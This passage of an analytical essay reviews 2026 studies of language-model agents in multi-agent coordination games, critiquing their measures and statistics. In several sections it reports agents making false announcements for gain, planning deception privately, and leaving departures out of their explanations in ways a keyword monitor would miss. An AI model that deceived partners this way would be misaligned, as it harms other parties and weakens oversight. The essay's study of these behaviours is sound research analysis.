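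The counting rule may account for part of the difference. GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had broken a promise. In one case, it reasoned that the players' different ways of capitalizing "stag" might indicate uncertainty. The study says it counted these early defectors among the agents that quit in the four-player line-ups, but doesn't say whether it did so for other group sizes.

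Under a permanent liar, the models that quit earned 2.42 per round on average and those that persisted earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues call this gap an "alignment tax," meaning earnings that cooperative models lose when grouped with hostile ones, but the gap follows directly from how the models were classified. With a permanent liar in the group, stag always earns 0 and hare always earns 3, so an agent's average payoff is three times the share of rounds in which it hunts hare. The quitters therefore hunted hare about 81 percent of the time and the persisters about 15 percent.

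In the intermittent liar's game, where persistence can succeed, quitters still earned 2.6 times as much as persisters, down from 5.4 times. If all the ordinary agents had persisted, they would have earned more than they could by quitting. Whether persistence is a weakness therefore depends on how reliable the bad partner is and on what the other partners do.

### A liar at the center

El Mir and colleagues also placed a permanent liar in a star network. The ordinary agents hunted stag 13 percent of the time when the liar was at the center and 28 percent when it was at an outer node. Outer agents hear only from the center, so a liar at the center sends the only announcement they can read.

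The study compares these figures with the 50 percent rate when everyone could see every message, and concludes that hidden messages and lying make each other worse. But agents who knew they were in a star hunted stag only 24 percent of the time even without a liar. Compared with that rate, a liar on the edge did no detectable extra damage, and only a liar at the center clearly reduced cooperation further.

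### When software reverses an agent's choice

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied a stag hunt that can succeed without every player. In their main setting, five copies of the same model play, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose stag. A stag hunter gets 4 if the hunt succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a hare hunter always gets 2.

A player in this game should hunt stag if there is at least an even chance that two or more of the other four will. If those four choose independently, this condition is met when each is at least about 39 percent likely to hunt stag. If all five players had to take part, with the same payoffs, the figure would be 84 percent. Because only three hunters are needed, the other four can still succeed if one player always hunts hare. Each of them should then hunt stag if the remaining three are each at least 50 percent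 likely to do so.

Agents chose one after another, and each stated its action with a confidence score and a one-sentence reason that later agents could read. In each group, software reversed the choices of one to four agents throughout the game. If such an agent chose stag, the public record showed hare, the game counted hare, and the same model wrote a new reason to match. The agents had no information about these reversals. The experiment covered seven models in games of one, two or four rounds.

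Liu and colleagues calculated the success rate both from the agents' original choices and from the actions that counted. With one agent in five reversed, the rate was 97 percent on both measures. With four in five reversed, it was 78 percent by original choices but only 12 percent by the actions that counted.

This looks like a collapse of cooperation, but most of it is arithmetic. Suppose all five agents choose stag.

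| Agents reversed | Stag hunters left | Does the hunt succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| **1 of 5** | 4 | Yes |
| **2 of 5** | 3 | Yes |
| **3 of 5** | 2 | No |
| **4 of 5** | 1 | No |

A group in perfect agreement is thus certain to fail once the software reverses more than two agents. With four reversed, the group can succeed on both measures only if the unreversed agent and exactly two of the others choose stag, which gives three stag hunters both before and after the reversal. If more than three agents choose stag, the group fails. Groups can even succeed because their members chose hare, since the software turns a reversed agent's hare into stag.

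The agents' behavior did change, though less than the final outcomes. Those whose choices the software left alone hunted stag less often as the number of reversed agents rose. Going from reading no stag reports to reading only stag reports was associated with a rise of about 50 percentage points in their probability of choosing stag. A rule of choosing stag whenever the share of stag reports is high enough for stag to give the higher payoff matched 83 percent of the agents' choices. This suggests that most of these models took the payoffs into account as well as the reports, although Llama 3.1 8B matched the rule only 62 percent of the time.

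The 78 percent figure doesn't show how the groups would have done without interference. Later agents had already read reversed reports when they made their original choices, and the five-player experiment had no trials in which every agent's choice stood. The fall from 97 to 78 percent therefore only roughly indicates how much the agents' own behavior contributed.

The public record was accurate about the actions that counted, although Liu and colleagues describe the communication as corrupted. When the record showed that an agent had hunted hare, that agent counted as a hare hunter in the game. An agent that became more cautious after reading several such reports was responding correctly to the game and had not been misled about the outcome. The reports also described moves already made, whereas cheap talk leaves the speaker free to do something other than what it said.

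The researchers recognize that their experiment can't isolate the effect of misleading messages, because the same intervention changed both the record and the outcome. They propose reversing an agent's report while carrying out its original choice. Another useful test would combine the researchers' rule that three of five agents are enough with El Mir and colleagues' planted liar. The four ordinary agents could then succeed by ignoring the one false promise and still believing the others, so a failure would reflect their own loss of trust.

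## Announcing one action and playing another

El Mir and colleagues programmed their planted liar to announce "stag" and hunt hare, so the reason it broke its word was known. Language models also depart from their announcements without being programmed to. The reason then matters because an agent that meant to mislead its partners may do so again, while one that changed its move in response to what it heard may be a good partner.

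Suppose an agent in the five-player weakest-link game announces an effort of 5 and then gives 2. It may have intended to give 2 and said 5 to get more effort out of the others. It may have meant to give 5, heard another player announce 2, and lowered its effort because anything above 2 would be wasted. Or the experimenters may have written the announcement, and the agent gave 2 in response to what the others announced. The agent planned to mislead the others only in the first case, but a record of announcements and actions looks the same in all three.

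Agents can also break their word without meaning to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that agents lack the ability to keep. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports an exchange in which Claude said that both agents would be cooperating if they chose option A, although A meant defecting. A partner who heard only the word "cooperation" would have expected the opposite action. In another exchange from the same study, Claude proposed that both agents cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. The messages and actions alone don't show whether Claude already planned to defect when it made the proposal.

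### When a false promise pays

Researchers have given language models both the weakest-link game and the diner's dilemma, which make a useful contrast. In the diner's dilemma, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, and the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more in value and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only a fifth of that increase, or 1.2. The diner therefore gains 3.8, whatever the others order, and each of the others loses 1.2. Each diner's net gain is 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

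Suppose a player promises to play the cooperative action, and the others believe it and cooperate. The table shows what the player gets by keeping the promise, by breaking it, and by openly announcing the other action so that everyone else plays it too. In the weakest-link game, the promised action is an effort of 5 and the other action is an effort of 2.

| Game | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise | Announces the other action | What each believer gets if the promise is false |
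|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest-link game** | 5 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| **Aumann's stag hunt** | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| **Diner's dilemma** | 3 | 6.8 | 2 | 1.8 |

In the weakest-link game, a false promise worsens the outcome without benefiting the liar, who gets no more than it would by honestly announcing 2, and 3 less than it would by keeping its word. In Aumann's game, a false promise is worthwhile only for a hunter who has already decided to hunt hare. In the diner's dilemma, breaking the promise is the best of the three options, even for a diner who is sure that everyone believes it.

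People's honesty also varies with the game, as the Pittsburgh results showed. In *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) later let some listeners see both a speaker's message and the speaker's previous action. Outcomes improved when the two matched and worsened when they conflicted.

### Announcements the agent did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models in six one-shot games, including the weakest-link game and the diner's dilemma. On average, the models departed from 56.6 percent of their announcements, all of which the researchers had assigned. The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its "actual action" and brief reasoning. They worked through the possible combinations of announcements, asked about each one five times, and took the most common answer as the model's decision.

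The study calls each departure a lie and sorts it by its effect on the agent and on the group, assuming that the other players do what they announced. The fishing examples in the table come from a game in which three players each catch up to five fish. They keep their catch unless the total exceeds nine, when the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The last column shows how often models made each kind of departure when it was available.

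| Class | Agent's payoff | Group | Example | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Rises | No worse off | Cutting effort from 5 to 2 when the others' lowest is 2 | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | Rises | Worse off | Announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one | 38.4% |
| **Altruistic** | Does not rise | Better off | Catching no fish instead of two when the others catch eight | 27.7% |
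| **Sabotaging** | Does not rise | No better off | Catching two fish instead of one when the others catch eight | 19.3% |

"Lie" is a misleading word for many of these departures, as the weakest-link game shows. If an agent is assigned an announcement of 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4 by keeping to its announcement and 2 by choosing an effort of 2. The others get the same either way, because the lowest effort is 2 in both cases.

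Departing from the announcement can also help everyone, including the players the agent supposedly lied to. Suppose an agent is assigned the announcement 1 and the other four players announce 4. If the agent gives 1, it gets 1 and each of the others gets −5. If it gives 4 instead, all five players get 4, which leaves each of the others 9 better off.

An agent that always matches the others' lowest announcement plays this game perfectly if the others do what they announced, but it also looks extremely dishonest because it often departs from its own announcement. The reported percentages fit a design with 36 cases per group size, pairing each of six possible announcements by the agent with each of six possible lowest announcements among the others. The two match in only six cases, so the agent must depart from its announcement in the other 30, or 83 percent. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash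 all had departure rates of exactly 83 percent in every group size, and the study classed all of these departures as win-win.

Qwen3-30B, by contrast, departed from only 3 to 6 percent of its assigned announcements in this game, so it looks the most honest of the models. It also played the worst, because a player that always kept to its announcement would average −0.42 over the 36 cases, while one that always matched the others would average 2.5.

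The same reasoning gives a benchmark for the headline figure. Suppose a model ignores its own assigned announcement and chooses using only the rules and the others' announcements. It will depart from half its announcements in a game with two actions and from five-sixths in a game with six. Three of the study's games have two actions and three have six, so its average rate would be two-thirds. GPT-5-mini's overall rate was 66.7 percent in groups of three, four and five. The average of 56.6 percent is below the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't depend on group size, which helps explain why the rate hardly changed between groups of three and five.

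The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own as well. But only a model that writes its own message can announce what it expects to do. A departure from an assigned announcement therefore shows only that the model gives the announcement little weight, and the model might still be truthful if it chose the words itself.

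### Breaking an announcement without mentioning it

The study also reports that most departures occurred without "verbalized awareness," meaning that the model's explanation didn't acknowledge them. GPT-5.1 rated the explanations for 20,428 departures on a five-point scale. The distribution below combines the published counts for all nine models.

| What the explanation did | Share of departures |
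|---|---|
| **Never mentioned the announcement** | 50% |
| **Mentioned it without acknowledging a departure** | 4% |
| **Acknowledged the difference in neutral language** | 30% |
| **Described it openly, for example as a lie or a broken promise** | 5% |
| **Reasoned strategically, for example about whether others would also depart** | 12% |

Most departures from an announced action went unacknowledged, largely because of two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which did not mention the announcement in more than 80 percent of their departures. Without those two, 42 percent of departures went unacknowledged. In five of the nine models, more than half the explanations acknowledged in some way that the action played differed from the one announced.

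The researchers interpret the result as unreflective pursuit of the payoff rather than deliberate deception, and warn that safety measures aimed at openly deceptive reasoning could miss it. The warning is reasonable, because a monitor that searches for words such as "deceive" would find little here. But the models had not written the announcements and their explanations had to be brief, so many had no particular reason to mention the announcements. An explanation may also fail to match the action. In one of the study's examples, Qwen3-30B's explanation supports keeping its promise to catch no fish and concludes that zero is best, but the recorded action is to catch five.

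### Ten rounds of the weakest-link game

Shi and colleagues let agents write their own announcements, in groups of five that played ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan that included its intended action. The agents then made public announcements one after another, so later speakers could see the earlier announcements. After reading all the announcements, they chose their actions. At the end of the round, each agent saw every agent's announcement, action and payoff, and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

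The researchers ran 20 groups for each combination of model and game. When all five agents used the same model, the weakest-link game produced these results.

| Model | Announcements broken | Broken in first round | Broken in last round | Average payoff | Highest payoff any agent got in a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.00 | 5 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 15.3% | 57% | 11% | 0.62 | 3 |
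| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 25.0% | 72% | 10% | 2.44 | 4 |

A payoff of 5 is possible only if all five agents give an effort of 5, so every Claude group must have reached the efficient equilibrium in every round. The player who gives the lowest effort in a group earns a payoff equal to that effort, and nobody in the group earns more. The last column therefore shows that the lowest effort never rose above 3 in any GPT-5.2 group or above 4 in any Llama group.

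Honesty and efficiency did not go together in the other two models. GPT-5.2 played the action it announced more often than Llama did but earned only a quarter as much. Its agents became far more truthful over the ten rounds, while their average payoff rose only from 0.38 to 0.64. An honest announcement of low effort helps the other agents avoid wasting effort, but it doesn't raise the group's minimum effort.

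Every group in the study could talk, so the results don't show that the announcements caused Claude's perfect record. Claude agents might also have given 5 without them. Sinishaw and colleagues found that strong models often reach the best outcome without messages when they know they are playing copies of themselves, but the agents in this study were not told which models they faced.

### Games with a reason to free-ride

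The same three models behaved very differently in the diner's dilemma.

| Model | Announcements broken | Average payoff | Usual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 96.7% | 2.00 | Announced cheap and ordered expensive |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 26.7% | 2.00 | Did the same in the first round, then mostly announced expensive truthfully |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 98.4% | 2.99 | Announced expensive and ordered cheap |

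Claude kept all its announcements in the weakest-link game, where a false promise gains nothing, but broke every one in the first round of the diner's dilemma, where a false promise can benefit the agent making it. In the second round, it broke 6 percent. The agents still ordered the expensive dish, so their announcements became more accurate but their payoffs did not change.

The prompts may have contributed to that sudden change. Before each choice, agents read that it was private, but after the round the whole group saw everyone's choices. An agent had to play the first round to learn that the others would find out. Claude's rate also fell from 100 to 17 percent between the first two rounds of a public goods game, in which each agent can keep tokens or put them into a shared pool. GPT-5.2's rate in that game fell more slowly, from 97 percent in the first round to 1 percent in the ninth.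 By then its agents had learned to announce truthfully that they would not contribute, and they were earning exactly 5, the payoff when nobody contributes.

In the diner's dilemma, Llama's groups broke almost every announcement but still earned nearly the full 3 each, because they played more cooperatively than they had announced. GPT-5.2's agents broke a similar number of announcements, but they did so by promising to cooperate and then not cooperating.

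In the volunteer's dilemma, agents that respond sensibly to each other's announcements can end up with a bad outcome for everyone. A volunteer gets 0. Everyone else gets 1 if at least one player volunteers, and −5 if nobody does. An agent that believes another player will volunteer therefore does better by not volunteering. In the first round, the Llama agents averaged −5, so nobody in any of the 20 groups volunteered. They also broke 98 percent of their announcements, so almost all of them had said they would volunteer. This could have happened because each agent counted on the others to keep their word.

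### What a private plan can reveal

The private plans allowed Shi and colleagues to ask whether agents had intended to break their announcements. Their premeditation rate is

(broken announcements that also differed from the private plan) ÷ (all broken announcements).

In the diner's dilemma, this rate was at least 98 percent for all three models, but in the volunteer's dilemma it was only 4.5 percent for GPT-5.2. Its agents usually announced the action they planned, then did something else after hearing the others. They broke 10 percent of their announcements in the first round and more than 30 percent from the fourth round on. The researchers interpret this increase as the agents learning to rely on other volunteers.

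The published figures for the weakest-link game imply a rate of about 75 percent for both GPT-5.2 and Llama. That seems high for a game in which lying brings no benefit, but the measure can count two honest changes of mind as a planned lie, because agents write their plans before they hear any announcements. For example, an agent might plan an effort of 2 and speak fourth. After the first three speakers announce 5, it decides that 5 is achievable and sincerely announces 5 too. The last speaker then announces 2, and the agent goes back to 2. Its announcement differs from both its plan and its action, so the measure counts it as premeditated, although the agent never meant to mislead anyone.

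Some evidence suggests that agents did revise their plans in this way. GPT-5.2's announcements in the weakest-link game differed from its plans in about 16 percent of cases, and in more than a quarter of those it then did what it had announced. The study labels such cases "intended deceptive," but an agent that changes its plan, announces the new one, and follows through has been honest.

The measure is also less clear when there are more than two actions. In the study's text, a premeditated deviation must follow the plan, but the formula requires only that the announcement differ from both the plan and the action. The two definitions are equivalent when there are two actions. With six effort levels, an agent can plan 3, announce 5 and give 4, which counts as premeditated under the formula but not under the text.

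Shi and colleagues asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say, which may suggest that the two can differ. They then showed the agent its plan again before it spoke and before it acted. This made it more likely that plans and actions would match, because a model that tends to stay consistent with the text in its prompt would often carry out whatever it had written. They acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice, and describe the rate as self-reported.

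The agents' plans may be better evidence of deception than the rate at which they announce one action and play another. An agent that writes "I'll announce 5 but give 2" has planned to lie, whatever happens next. Counting only such plans would exclude agents that changed their minds after hearing the others.

### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also placed one agent in a group with four agents of a different model. The table shows the lone agent's earnings per round minus the average of the other four, both when it announced first and when it announced last.

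| Lone agent | Other four | Diner's dilemma, first | Diner's dilemma, last | Weakest link, first | Weakest link, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | GPT | −1.55 | −2.45 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| **Llama** | Claude | −2.60 | −2.77 | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| **GPT** | Llama | +1.55 | +4.49 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| **Claude** | Llama | +4.04 | +3.56 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| **Claude** | GPT | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
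| **GPT** | Claude | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Llama did badly in the diner's dilemma whenever it played with GPT or Claude agents, whether it was alone or in the majority. A lone Llama agent that spoke first earned 0.82 among GPT agents and 0.02 among Claude agents, compared with 2.99 in all-Llama groups. These gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

The researchers attribute this to differences in how the models interpret announcements. In their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish regardless. Such a mismatch would be a problem in a system built from several companies' models, even though each model might work well with copies of itself.

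The explanation fits the groups with a GPT majority. When Llama spoke first, the GPT agents' deception rate was 79 percent. The Claude agents' rate was only 14 percent, yet Llama lost more to them.

Diners at a table split the bill equally, so one who cooperates by ordering the cheap dish always ends up exactly 5 behind one who orders the expensive dish. Llama's average gap of 2.60 therefore means it ordered the cheap dish about 52 percentage points more often than the Claude agents did. Since most of the Claude agents' announcements were honest, misplaced trust can explain only part of the difference.

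Llama's behavior in its own groups also counts against the explanation. In those groups, the agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. If they had treated announcements as commitments, each would have expected the others to order the expensive dish. Perhaps Llama tends to order the cheap dish in this game whatever the others announce, and false promises from GPT make that tendency slightly stronger or weaker. An experiment could test this by giving Llama the same partners and changing only what they announce.

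Speaking last lowered the lone Llama agent's payoff, especially among GPT agents, where it fell from 0.82 to 0.23. Shi and colleagues suggest that a trusting agent suffers more when it has more information. However, every agent sees all the announcements before it acts, so a late speaker knows no more than an early one at that point. Speaking order instead affects how much an agent knows when it makes its announcement, and whether the others hear that announcement before making their own. The models that profited did not consistently gain or lose by speaking last. A lone GPT agent among Llamas earned 4.15 when it spoke first and 6.31 when it spoke last, close to the maximum of 6.8, but a lone Claude agent earned slightly less when it spoke last.

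Payoff gaps were much smaller in the weakest-link game because no agent profits from another's misplaced trust. All five agents share the same minimum, so their payoffs differ only through their own effort, each step of which reduces an agent's payoff by 2. An agent that trusts a false promise and gives 5 when the minimum is 2 ends up 6 behind one that gives 2, but its extra effort benefits nobody, so the others have no reason to encourage it. The largest gap in the table, 0.38, corresponds to an average difference in effort of about a fifth of a step.

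Mixing models can leave every agent worse off even when the gap between them is small. Claude agents earned 5 each in groups of their own. Four Claude agents averaged 3.84 when a GPT agent joined them and spoke first, and 3.71 when a Llama agent did. A lone Claude agent among four GPT agents earned 1.45 when it spoke first and 0.78 when it spoke last. In all these mixed groups, the gap between the agents was close to zero, but the Claude agents earned roughly a quarter to five-sixths less than they did with copies of themselves.

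The order of speaking mattered here too. When the newcomer spoke last, after four Claude agents had announced their efforts, the Claude agents' average rose to 4.82 with GPT and to 4.20 with Llama. A high announcement may help more when the less reliable agent hears it before speaking. The lone Claude agent among GPT agents also got a higher payoff when it spoke first, which fits this explanation. But the lone Claude agent among Llama agents did not, and there were only 20 groups in each condition.

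### Declared attacks in a sustainability game

In a more complicated setting, announcements helped the group even though many were false. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 GPT-5-mini agents built up industry and military forces for up to 40 turns. Each turn, an agent could attack one neighbor and take some of that neighbor's industry. Polluting industry and military forces used up a shared environment, and if it ran out, everyone lost. The prompts included a false claim that agents could restore the environment.

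In some runs, agents could declare to their neighbors whether they would attack on the next turn, and whom. The table compares runs with and without declarations.

| | No declarations | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs in which the environment ran out** | 40% | 7% |
| **Share of the environment left at the end** | 26% | 42% |
| **Agents surviving** | 65% | 35% |
| **Attacks per run** | 303 | 334 |

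Declarations greatly reduced the frequency of collapse but did not make the agents more peaceful. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that declarations changed the form of the conflict, so that many agents were eliminated while the survivors had a better-preserved environment.

The fall in survival probably overstates the harm. The environment ran out in 40 percent of the runs without declarations, so the survival figure for runs without declarations could not exceed 60 percent if it counted everyone as dead when that happened. The reported figure is higher, so it must include agents that were still alive when the environment collapsed, and under the rules those agents lost.

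Agents acted differently from what they had declared 44 percent of the time when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65 percent when the prompt explicitly allowed it. Most of these false declarations were threats: agents announced an attack and didn't carry it out, or announced one target and struck another. Attacks after a promise of peace made up only about 0.4 to 2 percent of declarations. Because that is a share of all declarations, rather than of promises of peace, it doesn't show how reliable those promises were.

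Allowing agents to lie did not make the outcome worse. Among runs in which agents had no record of their neighbors' past honesty, survival was 40 percent when lying was allowed and 26 percent when it was not, and the environment was slightly better preserved. A threat that is not carried out does less damage than a broken promise of peace, so the number of false declarations is a poor measure of the harm they did.

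Some of the false threats may not have been lies. An agent declares its target a turn in advance, which gives the target time to build up its forces. The agent can see its neighbors' forces, so it then has good reason to attack someone else or nobody. Bhandary and colleagues compared declarations with actions but did not record private plans, so they can't tell a bluff from a threat the agent meant at the time.

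## Failed agreements between agents that mean well

Two agents can also break an agreement that each believes it is keeping. Suppose Aumann's hunters agree to hunt stag by the old oak, but each has a different tree in mind. Both do what they think they promised, so each hunts stag alone and gets 0. Each may then conclude that the other lied.

Agents can fail this way even when they trust each other. If a hunter is certain that the partner will hunt stag somewhere, hunting hare yields 8, while hunting stag has an expected payoff of 9 times the probability that they mean the same tree. Stag is the better choice only if that probability is above 8/9.

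Sending a message does not by itself establish a shared understanding. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used the term "grounding" for the process of establishing one. The worst failures are those that neither side notices, which *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) calls undetected misunderstandings.

The agents in the four-player stag hunt all knew the same two actions by the same names, so a one-word broadcast such as "stag" needed hardly any grounding. The success of these broadcasts is therefore weak evidence that agents can agree on a plan with many parts.

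### Half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested grounding with a task in which agents have no reason to mislead each other. Two agents must find a route through the same six-by-six maze. Each agent's map hides about half the cells, but together the two maps show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move and can describe the maze however they like. Another model extracts the route from their conversation, and the researchers check it under many possible coordinate systems so that unusual notation doesn't count as an error.

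Each of the 32 models also tried the mazes alone. About half solved nearly all of them with the full map. When a single agent had to combine the two partial maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse. Nearly every model did worse still when two copies of it each held one partial map.

The table shows how some of the pairs did. The progress score is the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered, so 1 means they reached it.

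| First speaker | Second speaker | Progress score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| **o3** | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| **o3** | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 64% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 75% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 54% |
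| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |

GPT-5 had essentially no gap, since the researchers traced its few failures to the grading software. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the others' results may understate what current models can do. The prompts also told agents that the game was timed and to hurry. Solo agents were told the same, but it may have hurt pairs more, because comparing maps takes extra messages.

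In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 failed to notice that one was giving coordinates row first and the other column first. The start and the goal were on the diagonal, where the order makes no difference, so their descriptions of both matched. They then disagreed about whether the cell (1, 2) was a wall, which could have exposed the misunderstanding, but the first agent accepted its partner's description over its own map. They agreed that moving down was safe, although the cell below was a wall.

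Which agent spoke first mattered because the first message tended to set the style of the conversation. When o3 opened, it wrote out its map, explained its coordinates and asked about specific hidden cells. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, it suggested a move to the right, and o3 partly copied this step-by-step approach instead of comparing whole maps. In the maze, both agents gain if the one that explains itself better speaks first, whereas in the battle of the sexes the first speaker could gain by proposing its favorite outcome.

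A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two GPT-4.1 mini agents, even though o3 then left the conversation. o3 helped less the longer the weaker agents had talked before it joined.

The choice of partner also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with Gemini than with a copy of itself. Two Claude agents sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the previous move, or split up to explore separately. The grading software could not handle separate routes, so Claude's score with its copy is probably too low.

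Across 53 pairings, agents made more progress when they shared their maps and confirmed where the start and goal were. A score for this behavior had a correlation of 0.69 with progress. The link remained after the researchers controlled for model strength, but they caution that it doesn't prove causation.

### Dividing shared resources

The maze rewards both agents for the same result, whereas Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave agents separate goals that could be compatible or in conflict. Two agents buy from a common supply of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a budget and three private projects that need particular resources. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing. Each agent can send up to five messages before buying, and a game lasts four rounds.

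In one of the published scenarios, each agent can earn at most 10 and has two ways to do it.

| | Second agent buys 3 gold, 3 stone | Second agent buys 4 gold, 6 wood |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent buys 1 gold, 6 wood** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 (too much wood) |
| **First agent buys 3 gold, 1 wood** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 (too much gold) |

As in the stag hunt, both agents like the same outcome best but can miss it by choosing separately. Here, though, no purchase guarantees a payoff, because the other agent can always cause a shortage. The agents also have to work out the payoff table, since neither knows the other's projects. Yao and colleagues calculate that this takes at least three messages: one agent describes its projects, the other proposes a division, and the first checks and confirms it.

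The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 720 games. When both agents could earn their maximum at once, pairs of the same model reached the best joint outcome in 70 percent of rounds with messages and 40 percent without. With messages, the rate was 87 percent for GPT-5 mini, 79 percent for Claude and 44 percent for Qwen. Pairs of Claude and GPT-5 mini did best, at 91 percent.

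When the agents' goals conflicted most, messages raised the rate from 7.5 to 33 percent. In that case, missing the best joint outcome is weaker evidence of misunderstanding, because each agent was instructed to maximize its own reward and may reasonably refuse a division that gives most of the total to its partner.

The researchers kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone in a single attempt when given all the information. This rules out impossible puzzles as the cause of the pairs' failures. But a model that solved a scenario once might not solve it every time, so some failures could still be ordinary reasoning errors.

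Some misunderstandings arose because both agents' lists used the labels project_a, project_b and project_c for different projects. In one exchange, an agent offered its partner 2 gold and 3 wood for "project_b," which is what its own project_b needed. The partner corrected it, and they reached the best outcome. In another, each agent quoted its own list to prove the other wrong about "project_c," and they never settled it. The agents could have worked this out, since they had been told in the prompt that the other party had different projects, but distinct names might have prevented the confusion.

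Yao and colleagues identify four kinds of breakdown:

- **Lost history.** In some games, one agent's memory was reset after every round. This lowered the rate of best outcomes by 6 to 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and Qwen, though not for Claude.
- **Sticking with an early plan.** When the agents' goals were fully compatible, 46 percent of the rounds with a workable but inferior division simply repeated the previous one. This is the closest parallel to hunters who keep hunting hare because it works.
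- **Splitting equally.** In 6 percent of all rounds, agents took equal amounts of a resource and missed a better division.
- **Losing track of the agreement.** Agents settled on amounts and then bought something else.

In an example of the last kind, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner agreed and bought exactly that. The proposer then bought 10 wood, hoping to complete its best project twice, and both agents got nothing. In its private reasoning, the proposer recalled the partner's stone "as discussed" but overlooked the partner's wood, contrary to the researchers' statement that the reasoning made no reference to the agreement.

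The agreement was self-committing because it used up all the wood, so an agent that expected its partner to comply could only lose by buying more. The proposer gave up a payoff of 9, so this looks like a mistake rather than a lie.

Other agents may have broken agreements deliberately. The sample reply in their instructions included the private thought "I should bluff." A model used to label the transcripts marked abandoned commitments in 17 percent of rounds, but this label covers both deception and forgetting.

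The repairs had mixed results. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, the researchers showed both agents all the projects from the start. Conflicting beliefs about the task fell from 37.5 to 1 percent of rounds, and excess demand fell from 12 to 8 percent. But the rate of best outcomes did not improve (53 percent before and 50 percent after). Agents abandoned commitments about as often as before, and they stuck with inferior plans twice as often.

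Yao and colleagues also tried two simpler instructions on Qwen and Claude pairs with strongly conflicting goals. Telling agents to share their project details raised the rate of best outcomes from 21 to 29 percent, while telling them instead to reason about the other's goals lowered it to 16 percent. With only 80 rounds per instruction, these changes amount to about six more successes and four fewer, so neither is strong evidence.

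### Agreeing on where but not on what

Software development requires even more detailed agreements. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to add different features to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

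Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one failure, the agents had clearly agreed which lines each would edit but had never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42 percent, an agent had explained its work clearly but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 percent, communication broke down, for example because an agent didn't answer a question. In successful attempts, agents more often confirmed the division of work and named exact files and lines.

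The merged program works only if every part does, much like a weakest-link game. In a test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. If each agent had independently done its part as reliably as in the pairs, the rates would have been about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four. The larger groups did worse than the number of parts alone would explain, though the sample is small.

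Asking agents whether they agree may not reveal a misunderstanding, because they think they agree. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a model write multiple-choice questions about a conversation, which the participants answered separately. Different answers can reveal a disagreement that nobody has voiced. In 18 real work meetings, the researchers' specially trained model found an average of 2.9 such disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed.

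The questions also helped language models. In a test where agents had to pool information, groups running a small Qwen model succeeded 24.6 percent of the time after ordinary discussion and 35.4 percent after answering the questions and talking again. Asking the agents to reconsider whether they still disagreed raised the rate only to 26.2 percent, although it led to more additional discussion than the questions did.

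Hunters could do the same by each marking their meeting place on a map separately, which would reveal the confusion over the oak before anyone faced a stag alone.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

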